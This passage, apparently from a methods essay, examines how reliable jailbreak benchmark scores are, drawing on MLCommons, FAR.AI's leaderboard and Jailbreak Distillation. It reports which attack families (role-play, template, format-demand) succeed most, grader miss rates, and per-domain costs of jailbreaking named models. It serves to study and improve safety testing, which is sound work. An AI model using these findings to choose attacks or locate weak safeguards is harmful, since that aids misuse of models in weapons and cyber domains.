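The example's invented variances are plausible for jailbreaks, though the evidence is thin. Nguyen and colleagues' averages for three models under three graders imply a model variance of about 209 and a model×grader variance of about 78. That ratio of 2.7 to 1 is close to the example's 2.5 to 1, but three models are far too few for a firm estimate. The example may also overstate how closely attacks agree. Two of its attacks with the same grader and the same 200 requests would correlate at 0.70, whereas Xu and colleagues' 13 attacks correlated at 0.49 on average.

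The coefficient also depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. If the tester wants to generalise only to other requests, with the same attacks and graders, the model×attack and model×grader variances count as part of what the test measures, and the first row's coefficient rises from 0.49 to 200/204, or 0.98.

### No published breakdown for jailbreak scores

No published study seems to have divided the variance in jailbreak scores among models, attacks, graders and requests, or to have run a full multitrait-multimethod test on the scores.

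*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) comes closest, with an analysis of broader safety scores across five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (programs that organise how a model works through a task). The coefficient was 0.25, and the model×benchmark interaction made up about 59% of the random variance. Using eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the coefficient to a predicted 0.51. With only five models, however, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the test could be nearly useless or very good. The benchmarks also cover different behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so models could rank differently on them even if jailbreak resistance were a single property.

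A proper study of jailbreaks would be affordable. Testing 20 models with ten attacks on each of 50 requests would take 10,000 responses, and having four graders judge each response would produce 40,000 verdicts. Finding enough independent models would be harder than paying for the responses.

A study of simulated personalities shows that a multitrait-multimethod test is also feasible. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had four language models play 75 public figures and fictional characters. They measured six traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, in three ways. Each simulated person filled in a questionnaire, chose between actions with preset scores, and wrote free answers that another language model graded.

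With five ways of describing each person to the four models, this gave 360 tests of the first three Campbell–Fiske requirements:

| Requirement | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Measures of one trait by different methods correlate above zero | 99% |
| They correlate more than measures that share neither trait nor method | 79% |
| They correlate more than measures of different traits by one method | 71% |
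| All three | 68% |

The traits differed widely on the harder comparisons, although the measures would have looked almost perfect if judged by convergence alone. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination met the third requirement only 18% of the time.

The same model answered all three kinds of question, so a shared style of answering could have inflated the agreement, as the researchers acknowledge. A jailbreak version of the test would compare models instead of simulated people, perhaps on jailbreak resistance, readiness to answer harmless requests and general capability.

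### Eleven attacks and one grader

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry consortium, comes closer to this kind of design than most jailbreak tests. It has 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Eight models received each request both on its own and inside jailbreaks. The results cover 11 attacks; the developers dropped a twelfth because of a grading problem.

Comparing each request with and without the attack removes any effect of the request or grader that is the same in both conditions. But it also removes M, the term in the earlier score equation for the model's own effect in every test, so a small Resilience Gap doesn't by itself mean that a model is safe. MLCommons grades models on their unsafe rate under attack, relative to a reference model, and also reports the gap.

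The gap averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models and 7.57 for all eight, which implies an average of roughly zero for the five larger ones. Small gaps, such as the 3.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B, could be due to chance, because at the average baseline rate of 11%, 264 plain responses give a 95% margin of error of about ±4 points.

Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that demand a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The averages for encodings, direct overrides and small changes to the text ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. These averages don't show whether different models are vulnerable to different attacks. To find out, we would need each model's results by attack, which MLCommons is withholding until it can attach margins of error.

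One automated grading pipeline judged every response. It scored whether a response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gave usable help, then combined the two scores into a verdict. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. If they did, the grader would have rated at least 37.9% of responses unsafe, but it rated only 18.65% unsafe under attack. The labelled responses were probably harder to grade than the rest, so their error rates can't be used to correct the published scores.

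Using a single grader also leaves the model×grader variance at its full size. Under the invented variances, a test with 11 attacks, 264 requests and one grader has a coefficient of 0.68. Doubling the attacks would raise it to only 0.70, while adding a second grader would raise it to 0.79.

MLCommons describes version 1.0 as a first run for estimating how much variance each part of the procedure adds, though it hasn't published the estimates. It found that human labels varied more with the model that wrote the response than with the person labelling it, and it plans to label responses from more models.

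### Thousands of attacks, one grading model

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* samples attacks much more widely. Its toolkit combines 67 techniques into more than 100 million possible attacks. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The random draw is close to what generalizability theory requires, because it represents a defined population of attacks. That population excludes adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI considered too expensive to run at this scale.

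The 360 requests cover five domains of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical content that would be dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. An attack first has to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Attacks that pass both stages are tested on all 72 requests in the domain, and those that succeed on at least 75% count as universal jailbreaks.

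Three automated graders check each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and all three must agree that it succeeded. They all run on GPT-5.4 mini, so they probably share many mistakes. Their joint verdict initially agreed with human labels on 86.0% of 600 responses. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts, which raised agreement to 89.0%. Because they relabelled only the disagreements, agreement could not have fallen.

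The graders rarely counted a failed attack as a success (2.3%), but they missed 23.6% of real successes. The miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%. The labelled responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no real successes, so the miss rate for those models is unknown.

The graders' miss rates also varied by domain, from 11.4% for cyber to 33.3% for biology. At the biology rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed it in biology, so the graders must miss some kinds of success less often than average. Still, the 75% test is probably harder to pass in biology than in cyber.

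FAR.AI also proposes a Minimal Standard, under which no known or easily found version of these attacks should reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Failing this standard is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but passing it is much weaker evidence of good ones because a determined attacker can adapt.

### The same prompts for every model

An adaptive attacker writes different prompts for each model, so one model may score worse just because the search against it went better. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running the compute-heavy searches in advance and testing every model on the same 500 prompts. The team used eight published attacks on four small models to turn 200 HarmBench requests into a large pool of jailbreaks, some for single messages and some for conversations, and picked the 500 from that pool.

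The single-message prompts that broke the most development models had an average ASR of 81.8% on ten other models, compared with 53.1% for randomly chosen prompts. But the stronger prompts were worse at telling models apart. With them, the 95% intervals were separate for 32 of the 45 pairs of models, compared with 39 for the random prompts. When nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, the models' ASRs can't differ much.

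The rankings were stable on a second benchmark that reused none of the original prompts, with only four of the 45 pairs reversed. But this benchmark drew on the same attacks, development models, requests and grader, so it tested whether the rankings hold for new prompts, not for new methods.

Fixed prompts can't exploit a weakness that only one model has, and developers can train against them once they are public. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues therefore say that their benchmark doesn't replace red-teaming. A tester can still compare models fairly without identical prompts by giving every model the same adaptive attacker with the same budget, and repeating the search several times to average out luck. That attacker then counts as one more attack in the design, alongside the fixed ones.

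### One number or a profile?

The headline price on FAR.AI's leaderboard is the cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one of the five domains, so it doesn't measure the cost of finding one that works in all of them.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | $58 | $278 |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
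| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

In biology, both models match the strongest models on the leaderboard. A filter probably explains much of Gemini's result, since Google's service blocked at least 97% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, but at most 3% in any other domain. A developer who saw only the headline result wouldn't know where the safeguards were missing.

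A buyer can use a single number to choose between models, and it is more precise than a detailed profile because it draws on all the data. For a model with an unsafe rate of 15%, the 95% margin of error is about ±4 points across all 264 requests but about ±14 points across the 24 requests for one kind of harm, so a detailed profile can consist largely of noise.

An average always gives some weight to each kind of harm, even if nobody chose the weights. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common requests for those kinds of harm are in real use. By this measure, systems with similar benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk.

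Even a good average predicts the result of a new attack moderately well at best, as the results of Xu and colleagues' 13 attacks showed. Someone who expects a particular attack needs that attack's result, with its margin of error, as well as the average.

A profile is useful only if it reflects the model rather than the method, and researchers can test that too. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) calculates a ratio that shows how much of a model's apparent pattern of preferences changes with the measuring instrument. A ratio near 0 means the pattern stays the same across instruments, and a ratio near 1 means it depends on the instrument. The same calculation would work for harm domains, with different attacks and graders as the instruments.

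FAR.AI's results allow a rough check. Success rates under random and expert-designed attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the five domains for Grok and Gemini. The profile seems to change little when the attacks change, at least for these two models. But both sets of attacks used the same techniques, requests and graders, so a different grader might still produce a different profile.
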